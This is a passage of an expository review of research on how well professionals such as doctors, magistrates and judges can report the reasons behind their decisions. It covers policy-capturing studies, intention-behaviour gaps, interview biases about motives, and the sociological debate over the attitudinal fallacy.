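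In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues recruited observers who made no choices of their own. Each observer saw all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. The original participants still knew their own weights better, with average correlations higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although they were not paid for accuracy. Their reports therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's test of being more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

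A match between stated and inferred weights does not prove that people learned their weights by introspection. Someone may state hers accurately because she already knew that she hates small homes, which an observer would not know. Morris and colleagues doubt that such prior knowledge explains all of the accuracy, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

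Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 on average, and the senior faculty among them expected 0.32. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Their prediction about the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right. Researchers in this field seem to have become too pessimistic about one kind of self-knowledge.

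The participants were not professionals deciding at work, though, and most of the differences probably made it easier for them to report their weights accurately. They chose for themselves from tables that named every attribute, made 100 similar choices in a row and answered questions straight afterwards. A doctor has to pick the cues out of a conversation, has been taught which ones should count, and may not be interviewed until a month later. She may also have reasons not to admit that a patient's manner affected her. But she cares more about the decision than someone choosing between hypothetical flats.

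Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including self-reported insight, reliably predicted it. An interviewer therefore can't identify reliable informants by asking people how well they know themselves.

### Asking for a rule that makes the choice

A loan officer who refuses everyone with a recent default, whatever else is in the file, cannot express that rule by dividing 100 points among the factors she considers. She might describe her decisions more accurately if someone asked her for the rule. In a 1983 study by Larcker and Lessig, participants judged the stocks of 50 companies and then, with a researcher's help, drew diagrams of how they had decided. The diagrams reproduced 84.4% of their judgements, compared with 73% for a linear model and 50% expected by chance.

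In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) developed a similar method with 37 Swiss students. The students said which features of a mobile phone they cared about, ranked them, and then chose one phone out of four in each of 30 trials. An interviewer then spent about 25 minutes helping each student turn their strategy into instructions precise enough for a computer. If a student eliminated phones that were "too expensive", the interviewer asked for the exact price limit. The students were shown screenshots of five earlier trials to help them remember, and they earned a franc for every choice the instructions predicted correctly. One student's rule was to drop any phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert, take the cheapest of the rest, and settle ties by size.

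For the 31 students whose rules the interviewers had recorded properly, the rules predicted 73% of choices. Guessing would have predicted 25%, and another student's rule 34%. Reisen and colleagues also tried 11 standard rules that used the student's own ranking of features. The best standard rule for each student predicted 66% of choices on average, although they did not tune these rules to the choices, which a regression would have done.

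In a second experiment, 27 students could also decline all four phones, and their rules predicted 66% of choices. That figure is better than it looks, because students made the same decision only 73% of the time when the same four phones came up again. If they were following one fixed rule and slipping at random, they followed it on about 85% of trials, so even a perfect description of the rule could have predicted only about 85% of choices.

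The rules described choices better than they described the search for information. In two thirds of the trials in the first experiment, students kept looking up information about a phone that their own rule had already eliminated. They may have wanted an overview of all four phones before applying the rule. Reisen and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have worked out a rule during the interview that fitted the choices on the screenshots. So even if a professional's stated rule reproduces most of her decisions, she may not look at things in the order the rule gives.

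### When the inferred weights are wrong

Weights inferred from a person's decisions are estimates and may be wrong. When they are, someone who described their own weights accurately in an interview can appear mistaken.

The usual cause is correlation between cues. If applicants with high incomes nearly always have good credit histories, a loan officer's decisions will look much the same whichever of the two she uses. When two cues correlate at 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. She would have to judge about five times as many applications to give an equally precise estimate. The films that Morris and colleagues used may have had this problem, since films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue. This could partly explain the lower correlation in their study.

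Different measures of a cue's importance also tend to disagree when cues are correlated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the unstandardised coefficient, which gives the expected change in the rating for each one-unit change in the cue and should stay the same when the correlations change. This helps in comparing sets of cases, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Researchers can remove the correlations by inventing cases, but they may then present professionals with applicants or patients they would never meet, and measure a strategy the professionals never use.

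Quite different weights can also produce nearly the same decisions. Six of the 11 standard rules that Reisen and colleagues tried were weighting schemes, ranging from equal weights to weights so steep that the top feature outweighed all the others combined. Each of the six predicted between 55% and 57% of choices. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* made this robustness famous as an advantage, because forecasters can predict well without finding the best weights. But the same robustness makes it harder to learn how a person decides, because a model can predict her decisions well with the wrong weights.

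Dhami's study of magistrates shows how much can depend on the choice of model. She sent 81 magistrates a booklet of invented defendants and asked whether to release each one unconditionally, release them on conditions or hold them in custody. She built her models from 27 cases, with nine cues that included the offence, the defendant's race and gender, the strength of the prosecution's case and whether the police had already granted bail. Afterwards the magistrates ranked the cues by importance. Seven of the cases appeared twice, and agreement between the two decisions averaged 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Twelve magistrates scored below 0.40, so they may not have had much of a stable policy for a model to capture.

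With only three cases per cue, Dhami could not fit a regression. She compared two simpler ways of adding up cues with a rule she called the Matching Heuristic, which works as follows:

1. Look at the most important cue. If it has its "critical" value, the one that this magistrate most often treated punitively, impose conditions or custody and stop.
2. Otherwise go to the next cue and do the same, up to a set number of cues.
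3. If none of them has its critical value, release the defendant unconditionally.

The heuristic described and predicted the decisions better than either adding rule, and typically needed only one cue. For some magistrates, that cue was named in bail law. For others, it was an "extra-legal" cue about the defendant or crime control, which magistrates did not report as influential. Dhami also had observers record real hearings in two courts. The heuristic again did better, and it relied on what the police, the prosecution or an earlier bench had decided.

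If this is right, some magistrates were passing along other people's decisions while believing that they weighed each case. But the comparison was unfair. One of the adding rules set a cue's weight by splitting the cases into two groups, such as men and women, and taking the higher of the two groups' rates of punitive decisions. A cue that made no difference would still get a weight equal to the magistrate's overall rate of punitive decisions. In Dhami's worked example, all nine weights lie between 0.67 and 0.78. Such a rule could never fit a magistrate who relied on only one cue, but an ordinary weighted sum could, with one large weight and eight zeros.

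*Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (Bröder, 2002) applied the model-fitting procedure from the published version of the study to simulated data and found that the conclusions drawn from it were not valid. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) compared the heuristic with weighted sums on 639 traffic court files, let the number of cues vary for each model, and did not reproduce the heuristic's advantage. Traffic sentencing is different from bail, so this doesn't settle what the magistrates did. A more direct test would give magistrates pairs of cases that differ only in whether the police had granted bail. If their decisions changed with police bail and they still ranked it near the bottom, this would show a gap between what they said and what they did without relying on a choice of model.

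## From a stated intention to a decision in a real case

A magistrate may know which facts ought to decide bail and sincerely intend to rely on them, yet still defer to the police in the next case. She would have described her intended rule correctly, but it would often fail to predict her decisions. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap. It arises partly because researchers ask about typical cases, and partly because professionals make real decisions under conditions that nobody mentions in an interview.

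### General rules and particular cases

A doctor tells an interviewer that she doesn't prescribe antibiotics for sore throats. She is probably thinking of a healthy adult with a mild infection. Her next patient with a sore throat had pneumonia last winter and is about to spend a month on a fishing boat, so she writes the prescription. She still holds her general view, but the interviewer had asked about a kind of patient, and this man's history and plans gave her reasons to treat him differently.

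Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, explained many weak links between attitudes and behaviour as mismatches between the attitude measured and the act observed. They described attitudes and acts by four elements: target, action, context and time. In the research they reviewed, attitudes were strongly related to behaviour only when the two matched closely on at least the target and the action. Psychologists now call this the compatibility principle. It implies that a general statement will predict a specific act poorly, as general attitudes to birth control did in the contraceptive study. Even a well-made questionnaire can predict behaviour poorly if it measures the wrong attitude. Armitage and Christian mention a 1937 study in which Stephen Corey used an established, reliable scale to measure students' attitudes to cheating and found a correlation of only 0.02 with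 their behaviour.

A researcher can respond by asking a narrower question or by observing more cases. If the doctor keeps to her rule nine times in ten, someone who watches a single consultation has a one in ten chance of seeing an exception and calling her inconsistent. Over 50 consultations, about five would be exceptions. General attitudes predict the total of many acts much better than they predict any single act. But if she prescribed antibiotics to most of the 50 patients, the compatibility principle could not be used to defend her claim.

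The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the more radical argument that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which was based on her work at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In her example, a canoeist about to go down a series of rapids may plan a route in detail from the bank, keeping left and then passing between two rocks. Once in the water, she responds to the current with skills that the plan does not describe. The plan is still useful because it gets her into a good position to use those skills.

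Suchman also filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had planned how a user would do each job, and the system chose its instructions to fit that plan. It could detect only a few of the users' actions, such as pressing a button. When users misread an instruction or tried something else, it often kept giving instructions for a situation they were no longer in.

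If Suchman is right, professionals do use the rules they give interviewers, but an interviewer cannot deduce the next decision from those rules. Afterwards, people also use their plans to describe what they did, and leave out the improvising. Her argument applies better to some work than others, since a pharmacist checking a maximum dose has much less room to improvise than a canoeist. It can also excuse too much, because if a rule only guides people, a professional can claim to have been guided by it whatever she does, unless the interviewer has recorded her exceptions beforehand.

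### Clinicians' intentions and later behaviour

In *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour* (2006), Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues looked for every study that had measured what health professionals intended to do and then what they did. They found ten studies, with usable data on 1,623 of the 3,777 professionals approached. The behaviours included washing hands, educating patients, keeping records and choosing drugs. In a typical study, nurses or doctors rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they intended to do something.

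Five studies asked the professionals themselves what they had later done, and the correlations with intention ranged from 0.37 to 0.56. Five used observation or records, and there the correlations ranged from −0.42 to 0.52, with a median of 0.14. One study belongs to both groups. It measured how often 120 nurses in four American hospitals followed the rules on hand hygiene, and their intentions correlated at 0.39 with what they reported and 0.09 with what observers saw. (The review's text also gives "correlations" of 0.0 to 0.40 for studies with well-matched measures, but those figures are the shares of variance explained.)

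A nurse who thinks of herself as careful will tend to report both a strong intention and frequent hand-washing, so the two answers can agree even if neither accurately reflects how often she washes her hands. But the two groups of studies also differed in how closely the question about intention matched the measure of behaviour. The match was close in four of the five studies that used self-reports, and poor or unclear in four of the five that used observation or records. The compatibility principle may therefore explain some of the drop from one group to the other. The hand hygiene study is better evidence because it compared both measures of behaviour with the same nurses' intentions.

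Records were also an imperfect measure of behaviour. One study used nurses' notes to judge whether the nurses had taught patients about their care, and found correlations of 0.08 and 0.02 between intention and behaviour. Nurses may have taught patients without writing it down. In another study, the intended behaviour was keeping records, so the notes measured it directly, and the correlation was 0.41. The lowest correlation in the review, −0.42, comes from a study of only 19 doctors and could easily be due to chance.

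A correlation also doesn't measure how far people fall short of their intentions. If every nurse cleaned her hands exactly half as often as she intended, the correlation would still be perfect. If they all intended to do it every time, their intentions would not vary and so could not correlate with their behaviour, however often they forgot.

Eccles and colleagues concluded that intention seems to be a valid stand-in for behaviour when researchers are developing ways to change clinical practice. This is generous given a median of 0.14, though they warned that studies relying on self-reported behaviour would probably overestimate the effects of such efforts. They also cite a review of 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour, but they did not identify any of these experiments as being about clinicians. A medium-to-large change in intention produced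 a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

### What an imagined case leaves out

When people say how they would decide, they usually imagine a single case, with all the information ready and nobody waiting. A doctor who describes a rule with six checks to an interviewer may make only two of them when she is running 40 minutes late. Someone who has already dealt with 30 nearly identical cases that morning may also skip checks. A junior doctor who would readily reject a treatment in a written case may hesitate when the consultant who proposed it is standing beside her. All three may still believe in their rules and would give them again if asked.

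A default can settle a decision before a professional thinks about the rule they say they follow. Suppose a bank's software fills in a five-year term on every loan application. A loan officer may explain well how she would choose a term for a given borrower, but she applies that reasoning only when something prompts her to change the preset. If the term stays at five years, the log doesn't show whether she considered it. If the bank changed the preset to four years and the average term fell while the applicants stayed similar, this would be good evidence that the preset had been determining many of the terms. Routines can have the same effect without software, as when a ward orders the same blood tests for every new patient.

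### Bail on paper and in court

*Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1975) compared written cases with real hearings. A student visited 18 judges in San Diego and asked each to set bail for eight men accused of robbery. The judges believed the cases came from court archives, but Ebbesen and Konecni had written them, varying the sums requested by the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, whether the man had a criminal record, and how strong his ties to the area were. Strong ties meant a job, a family in San Diego and at least four years' residence there.

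Ties to the area explained the most variation in bail, followed by the prosecutor's request and then the criminal record. The defence lawyer's request had no significant effect. Giving local ties the most weight seems sensible, since bail is meant to make sure the accused comes back for trial, and someone with a home and job nearby is less likely to leave.

Observers then recorded 106 real hearings before five of the same judges, in which bail followed the prosecutor's request very closely. For a fairer comparison, Ebbesen and Konecni selected the 63 hearings in which the requests, record and ties matched the values in the written cases. The table shows roughly how much each factor changed the average bail, calculated from the amounts they report.

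| Difference between defendants | Written cases | Matching hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor requests a high sum, not a low one | +$1,000 | +$2,300 |
| Weak ties to the area, not strong ones | +$1,100 | +$500 |
| Criminal record, not a clean one | +$600 | About zero |

Ebbesen and Konecni thought that ties had virtually no effect in court, but their own estimates suggest a smaller effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The prosecutor's request clearly mattered much more in court than in the written cases. The judges had seen this request in the written cases too, so missing information cannot explain the change. In court, an official made the request in person at a brief hearing, which gave the judge a figure he could accept or adjust. When he decided the written cases, a student was watching him, and he may have wanted to look impartial.

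There are other explanations. Thirteen of the 18 judges were not in the court study, so some of the difference may come from the judges rather than the setting. Prosecutors may also learn what a judge will accept and request that amount. The judge's decisions would then match their requests even if he were applying his own policy. This could not happen in the written cases, because the researchers chose the requests.

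Decisions that followed the prosecutor's request still reflected the facts of the case, because prosecutors based their requests mainly on how serious the crime was. The *Bail Bond Protocol Final Report*, which summarises several decades of later research, also reports that the seriousness of the charge tends to matter most, and that findings on criminal record and community ties are inconsistent. Dhami's magistrates relied on earlier decisions too, but according to *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

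The San Diego judges never said how they set bail, so the 1975 study compares decisions in imagined cases with decisions in real ones, rather than what judges said with what they did. *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1985), by the same researchers, makes the broader claim that criminal justice officials believe they follow different policies from the ones that guide their decisions. The 1975 study supports a different concern, about policy capturing. Even if a judge's stated weights perfectly matched the weights inferred from her decisions on written cases, she could still use different weights in court.

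### Forty-one consultants on video

*Do consultants do what they say they do?* (Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand, 2022) compared what senior hospital doctors said about their usual style with what they did in many of their real consultations. The study looked at shared decision making, in which doctor and patient work out together which option suits the patient best. Health organisations widely recommend it, so doctors have a reason to say they practise it.

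The doctors' descriptions of themselves came from a survey the team had reported in *Shared decision making* (Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand, 2020), done at the same large Dutch hospital. Each doctor thought of a patient with a common medical problem and picked one of five statements about who usually makes the decision. The researchers classed doctors as "paternalistic" if they answered that the doctor decides, "informative" if they answered that the patient decides, and "shared" if they answered that both share responsibility for deciding.

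Between five and ten months later, the team began to record 41 of the consultants, from 18 specialties, and continued until April 2019. They filmed each one with between 15 and 24 patients, 781 in all. They dropped 36 consultations because of poor sound and 18 because nobody made a decision, which left 727. In each of these they identified the main decision, the one about the patient's chief complaint, and scored it on a scale called OPTION5. A rater gives the doctor from 0 to 4 points for each of five kinds of effort:

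1. pointing out that there are options and that a decision is needed
2. supporting the patient in becoming informed or thinking the options over
3. explaining the options
4. asking what the patient prefers
5. working that preference into the decision

The total is then rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Two raters scored 179 of the consultations independently and agreed very closely.

The average score was 16.8, well below the proposed cut-off of 25 for limited involvement.

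| Usual style, according to the consultant | Consultants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 16 | 18.9 |
| Informative | 11 | 15.6 |
| Paternalistic | 14 | 15.0 |

Even the small differences in the table are unreliable, because the 727 consultations come from only 41 consultants. When Driever and colleagues took this into account, the style a consultant reported was not significantly related to the score. After adjusting for the type of decision and the length of the consultation, they estimated that paternalistic consultants scored 1.6 points lower than those who reported sharing decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points lower to 4 points higher, which is compatible with a modest difference but not a large one. The consultants also knew that the researchers were assessing how they made decisions, which would if anything have encouraged them to involve patients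 more.

The type of decision and the length of the consultation predicted the score much better than the consultant's description. *Shared Decision-making in Different Types of Decisions in Medical Specialist Consultations* (Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand, 2022) analyses the same recordings and reports average scores of 19.2 for main decisions about treatment, 14.6 for those about tests and 3.8 for those about follow-up. Scores averaged 9.2 in consultations of up to ten minutes and about 26 in those longer than 20 minutes. A consultant who reports one usual style is therefore summarising decisions that he handles very differently.

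Longer consultations may give doctors time to involve patients, or involving patients may make consultations longer. Driever and colleagues cite a review of 13 randomised trials in which nine found no difference in length with shared decision making, so sharing decisions does not always take much longer. Only 44 of the doctors in the survey named anything that kept them from sharing decisions. Of those, just two mentioned lack of time, and nearly half named patients' inability to take part. Time pressure may be easy to overlook when a doctor is picturing a single patient, though Driever and colleagues point out that the busiest doctors may not have answered the survey.

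### Misjudgement or another meaning of "shared"

Driever and colleagues conclude that the consultants cannot assess their own behaviour, and call them "unconsciously incompetent" at sharing decisions. This description doesn't fit the 14 who called themselves paternalistic, since their low scores matched their own account that they made the decisions. The 16 who reported sharing decisions also scored low, which might mean that they misjudged themselves or that they meant something else by "sharing".

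The questionnaire asked about responsibility for the decision, while OPTION5 measures what the doctor does in reaching it. If a surgeon recommends an operation without mentioning an alternative and the patient readily agrees, both may feel responsible for the choice, but the surgeon will score badly. Researchers also disagree on how to define shared decision making. According to *Shared decision making in oncology*, published models differ on whether the patient's behaviour counts as well as the doctor's. OPTION5 scores only the doctor's efforts, so the doctor may score low even when a patient arrives with a list of options, argues for one and shares fully in the decision.

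The doctors' other survey answers also suggest a narrower idea of sharing. Of those who preferred to share decisions, 92% said they told patients about the treatment options and 90% said they explained the advantages and disadvantages. But only 45% said they made clear that a decision was needed, and 34% said they wanted to know how the patient wished to be involved. Many thus reported skipping steps that researchers consider essential. Doctors also admitted that they fell short of their own ideals, since 31% said they were usually paternalistic but only 20% preferred to be.

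Patients also used the word "shared" loosely. In *Patients' preferred and perceived decision-making roles, and observed patient involvement* (Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand, 2022), which covers the same 781 patients, 43% thought they and the doctor had shared the decision. The average score in those consultations was 19.1, almost the same as the 18.9 for consultants who reported sharing. If a score below 25 proves that a consultant was wrong to report sharing, many of these patients were wrong too.

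A looser meaning of "shared" can explain the low scores, but it doesn't so easily explain why all three groups scored nearly the same. If the consultants all used the word in the same loose sense, those who chose it should still have scored clearly higher than those who said they decided alone. The scale does pick up differences that patients notice. Scores averaged 26.0 where patients thought they had decided themselves, 19.1 where they thought they had shared the decision, and 11.8 where they thought the doctor had decided.

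But the patients were asked an easier question. They described one consultation, while each consultant had given a single answer, months earlier, about a common medical problem in general. By the compatibility principle, the patients' answers should match the scores better even if the consultants knew their own behaviour just as well. Averaging 15 or more consultations per doctor reduces the consultants' disadvantage but does not remove it, because the recordings included rare problems and routine follow-ups that they may not have had in mind. Consultants also seldom watch their colleagues with patients, so they may know roughly what they do without knowing whether it is more or less than others do.

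The low scores therefore seem to be partly a matter of definition. The similarity between the groups suggests that researchers can learn very little from a consultant's label for his usual style. It is still unclear whether consultants also misjudge particular consultations. The team could find out by asking each consultant, straight after a consultation, the same question as the patient and which of the five OPTION5 steps he had just taken. If he claimed to have explained the alternatives but the recording showed that he never mentioned any, his definition of "shared" could not explain the discrepancy.

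## How the interview shapes the reasons people give

Even if a researcher asked the consultant precise questions as his patient left the room, the consultant would still be explaining his work to an outsider. He would want to seem competent, and the researcher would expect him to have had reasons. This matters most for questions about motive, because a recording can show that he never mentioned an alternative but not why he left it out.

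### One answer, five problems

Suppose a hospital buyer tells an interviewer that she renewed a contract for surgical gloves because the supplier offered the best value. Small and Cook describe five problems that can make people misreport their motives, and any of them could affect her answer.

Sometimes people simply lie to the interviewer. A buyer may hide that she chose a supplier because its sales manager is her cousin. People also lie about smaller things, as when an office worker hides that she used an AI tool because her colleagues look down on it.

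An interviewee may honestly misremember what she knew when she decided, which is called recall error. For example, a price comparison she remembers clearly may have arrived a week after she signed. Memory gaps grow with time, and people also tend to assume that whatever comes to mind easily influenced them.

Reasonableness bias is the tendency to give motives that sound sensible. A buyer may have renewed a contract because she was sick of negotiating, but buyers don't like to admit that. The sociologist Howard Becker observed that people asked "Why are you late for work?" are expected to give a good reason. A broken-down train is acceptable, but wanting to sleep in is not, even if it is true. Small and Cook also cite people who ran out of a house after an explosion and later said they had wanted to get out before it blew up, though they could not have known that more blasts would follow.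 Raymond Gorden, who described the case in 1972, attributed their explanation to confusion about the order of events, so this bias is not clearly separate from recall error.

The contract may also have renewed automatically, without anyone deciding, because the buyer missed the cancellation deadline. If she describes this as a choice, she shows intentionality bias. Small found something similar when he asked people why they had confided in a particular person. Several had talked to whoever was around, but people rarely answered "I don't know", and being asked why encouraged them to supply a motive, such as the person being a good listener.

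Finally, value may have been only one of her reasons. The nurses also liked the gloves, and a new supplier would have meant weeks of paperwork. Small and Cook use the term "single-motive bias" for the tendency to give only one reason when there were several. Once people find an adequate answer, they tend to stop searching their memory, and interviewers tend to stop asking.

An interviewer who mistakes one problem for another can make the answers less accurate. If the buyer has given only one of her three true reasons and the interviewer treats her as a liar, she may come up with motives that played no part in her decision. Small and Cook found 25 interview-based studies of motives in four sociology journals between 2015 and 2019, and most did not explicitly discuss which of these problems they faced.

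### Remedies and their conditions

Researchers have tried more than a dozen remedies, which Small and Cook sort into three types. External remedies use evidence from outside the interview, internal ones rely on how the interviewer words a question, and interactional ones rely on how the interviewer responds as the conversation develops. The examples below show how they might be used with the buyer.

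| Suspected problem | Possible remedy | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Interview her again once she trusts the interviewer more | Interactional |
| Recall error | Check when the price comparison arrived | External |
| Reasonableness bias | Ask if she would have renewed at a price 5% higher | Internal |
| Intentionality bias | Ask how the renewal came about, not why | Internal |
| Single-motive bias | Ask what else counted | Internal |

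An external remedy works only if the outside evidence bears on the same question as the interview. The date on the price comparison shows whether it could have influenced her decision to renew. A colleague's opinion about why she renewed is much weaker evidence, because he cannot see her motives either. In Small and Cook's example, a woman says she had a child because she loves children. Her partner says the pregnancy was an accident, but he may only be reporting his own ambivalence. It would be more informative to know whether she was using contraception at the time.

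Internal remedies depend on how well psychologists have established the mental process behind them, and on whether it applies to the people in the study. Lying takes effort, for instance, so an interviewer might try to make it harder by giving people something else to do. Small and Cook mention researchers who have talked to people who were driving or exercising. They also cite an experiment in which people memorising long strings of letters were more honest than people memorising short ones, but that is weak support for interviewing the buyer while she drives. Questions about changed circumstances seem more promising. In rural China, Cook met parents who said that they valued sons and daughters equally. When she asked what they would have done if a particular son had been born a daughter, their answers showed that their plans for more children depended on the child's sex. But the buyer could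 still protect her first answer by saying that she would never have paid 5% more.

Small and Cook judge interactional remedies by whether answers shift in the direction that the suspected problem predicts. They describe an immigrant from El Salvador who stayed in San Francisco when her husband moved to Washington. She first told the sociologist Cecilia Menjívar that she stayed because she disliked snow. Pressed at their next meeting, she explained that she had found baby-sitting work and could support herself. Small and Cook count this as progress, and it probably was, but the later reason is also more respectable, so reasonableness bias could have produced the same shift. A changed answer is better evidence when it reflects less well on the speaker than the old one, and when the interviewer did not suggest it.

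### Speaking for the profession

Professionals can also draw good reasons from their training. A nurse who explains how she checks a patient's identity before giving a drug will probably describe reading the wristband and asking for a name and date of birth. This is what a competent nurse does, and she may give the answer without thinking of any particular patient. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and colleagues, whom Small and Cook quote, concluded from studies of people's social contacts that informants report norms, or "what goes with what", instead of "dredging up actual events".

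Lois Dean noticed the same thing in the 1950s, when factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. She thought they had unconsciously answered a different question, such as how often it was appropriate to go. The nurse's answer may likewise accurately describe what nurses ought to do. A researcher can learn from it which departures she would feel obliged to justify, but not how many wristbands she reads.

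Such an answer can be sincere even if the person acts differently. Jerolmack and Khan describe Charles Warriner's study of a small Kansas town where people said in public that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town dry, while many of them drank moderately at home. Warriner thought their public statements sincerely expressed what the community stood for. Similarly, a nurse in a recorded interview with a stranger is speaking for her colleagues as well as herself.

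An interviewer can get round this by asking about a breach of the norm. Gorden thought people are more aware of the particular acts that would violate a norm than of the norm itself. The interviewer could describe a nurse who doesn't check the wristband of a patient she has looked after all week, and ask what her colleagues would say. The answer would show whether the ward tolerates this shortcut, but not how often anyone takes it.

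### Asking about the last case

An interviewer who asks a doctor "How do you decide whether to send a patient with a headache for a scan?" is asking for a rule that covers every patient. The doctor may never have put such a rule into words, so she composes one on the spot that is more general and orderly than her practice.

Jerolmack and Khan point to a similar contrast in an American study of teenagers. A survey asked how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. Interviewers asked whether they had ever been in that position, and how they did decide. The survey produced clear answers and the interviews vague, even contradictory ones, which Jerolmack and Khan find unsurprising, since a hard choice in real life is messier than an imagined one. (The survey also offered a fixed list of answers, which makes any reply look tidy.)

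The interviewer could instead ask the doctor, "Think of the last patient you saw with a headache. What happened, from when they came in to when they left?" She then cannot pick a case that shows her at her best. The question also doesn't assume that she made a decision or name factors she should have considered. The interviewer can then ask what she did next, who else was involved, and whether it could have gone differently at any point. Becker found that people answered his "why" questions briefly and defensively, but gave fuller accounts that included what other people had done when he asked how something had happened.

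Some evidence supports asking about the last occasion. According to Small and Cook, Philip Brenner got more accurate answers by asking when people last went to a religious service than by asking how often they went. His questions were about whether people did something, and it is less certain that asking about the last occasion also improves reports of reasons. A clinician's last patient may also have been unusual, so an interviewer with access to the appointment list could choose several patients and ask about each.

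### The attitudinal fallacy

Jerolmack and Khan's objection goes deeper than wording. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sociologists often want to explain what people do in particular situations.
2. What people say is often a poor guide to what they do.
3. Lying and forgetting are not the only causes. People work out what to do together with whoever else is present, so both their words and their acts depend on the situation.
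4. An interview is a different situation from the one the researcher wants to explain, and it takes the person away from the others involved.
5. Researchers should therefore not infer acts from accounts unless they have evidence that accounts of that kind predict acts of that kind. Doing so without such evidence is the attitudinal fallacy.
6. Ethnographers, who spend long periods observing people in their daily lives, see the act in its setting and hear what people say about it there. Their method is therefore often better for explaining what people do.

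Jerolmack and Khan's most striking evidence for the second step concerns employers. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian asked employers in a survey whether they would hire a black applicant with a criminal record, and compared the answers with what happened when such men applied for jobs. By Jerolmack and Khan's figures, 61.7% said they would hire him, and 14.7% called such an applicant back. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency, because an employer with 30 applicants for one job will not call back most of the people he would be willing to hire. The survey also asked employers to predict how they would treat an imagined applicant rather than to explain a decision they had already made.

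They also draw on Annette Lareau's research on families, in which working-class and middle-class mothers expressed similar beliefs about raising children. When Lareau observed them at home, the middle-class parents reasoned with their children and filled their time with lessons and organised sport. The working-class parents gave their children more free time and set firm rules. The parents took these habits so much for granted that they could not easily describe them to an interviewer.

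The fifth step is sound and requires only evidence that many researchers could collect. The sixth does not follow from it, because even if people's accounts of their motives are unreliable, an observer's guesses about those motives may be unreliable too. Jerolmack and Khan partly concede this when they accept that ethnography may not give definitive answers about why people act. They also accept that polls can predict votes and that interviews help to reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher cannot observe.

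### Replies from other sociologists

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, say it is too narrow to ask only whether attitudes match behaviour. They use interviews to learn how people classify others, what they imagine and what makes them feel worthwhile. That is a fair defence of their own research, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a doctor ordered a scan.

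Lamont and Swidler also argue that watching a situation does not tell the observer why people acted as they did, because much of what matters to them, such as family obligations or a prison record, is not visible there. An observer might likewise see two doctors order different tests for similar patients and never learn that one of the doctors is being sued. Lamont and Swidler admit that interviews have the opposite weakness of making lives seem too coherent.

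Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, offered three suggestions for moderating the critique, using examples from the sociology of culture and cognition, as they had, and Paul DiMaggio commented in the same journal issue. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, counts both Cerulo and DiMaggio among those who think researchers can get around the worst problems of inferring behaviour from interviews. Lamont and Swidler cite DiMaggio on the ways researchers have found to correct inaccurate answers, even on subjects as delicate as racial prejudice. But researchers can correct answers only after finding out how wrong they usually are, which for answers about behaviour means checking them against behaviour. Those who reply this way therefore accept the demand in Jerolmack and Khan's fifth step and hold that researchers can meet it.

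Stephen Vaisey, another critic, argued that words predict actions fairly well. Tavory cites an average correlation of 0.52 between them, which would account for about 27% of the variation in behaviour. Vaisey considers that correlation conservative. Jerolmack and Khan had already objected that most of the psychological findings come from laboratories. The 0.52 figure is also far above the median of 0.14 for clinicians' intentions when researchers measured behaviour through observation or records. The lower figure is probably the better guide for professionals at work.

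The two sides are closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. The 25 studies of motives in Small and Cook's paper include one that Jerolmack himself wrote with Edward Walker, on why people harmed by fracking still supported it. That study relied at least partly on interviews.

### Sorting the transcript

Tavory thinks both sides ask too general a question, because different parts of one interview support different conclusions. A hospital doctor might make three remarks. "The lab rang at four, and I moved her to intensive care" describes a process. Tavory would treat it as open, meaning a researcher can cautiously take it as information about what happened. "I'd accept ten false alarms to catch one stroke" may be closed. If she had never considered that trade-off before the interviewer raised it, a researcher can't learn anything about her practice from the number. "You're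 the patient's last line of defence" is refracted. It indicates how doctors around her talk about their job, and perhaps how she thinks about it, but a researcher can't infer directly from it what she did for any patient. Tavory believes most interview material is refracted.

Researchers can also use interviews to predict a decision when making it resembles being interviewed. Tavory's example is voting, because a voter responds to names on paper much as she would respond to a pollster. If that is right, interviews should predict the decisions of an official who works from written applications better than those of a judge who faces a prosecutor at a bail hearing.

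Tavory also points out that other people hear what someone says and adjust to it. Friends who know that a guest is vegetarian don't serve her steak. Similarly, if a surgeon says she won't operate on anyone over 90, family doctors may stop referring such patients to her. Her records will then match her stated rule, even though she hasn't had to apply it. A researcher who finds such a match should check whether the person had any chance to break the rule.

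### Why a teacher left something out

Decisions not to act are a good test of the dispute. In one of the studies that Small and Cook list, Chana Teeger asked why teachers did not teach their students to attend to the effects of apartheid on their society. A sociologist who spent a year in one of these classrooms could establish that the teacher never raised the subject, and see how the teacher responded if a student did. But she could not see whether the teacher had decided against including it, had run out of time, or had never thought of it. A school that wanted different lessons would need to know the reason.

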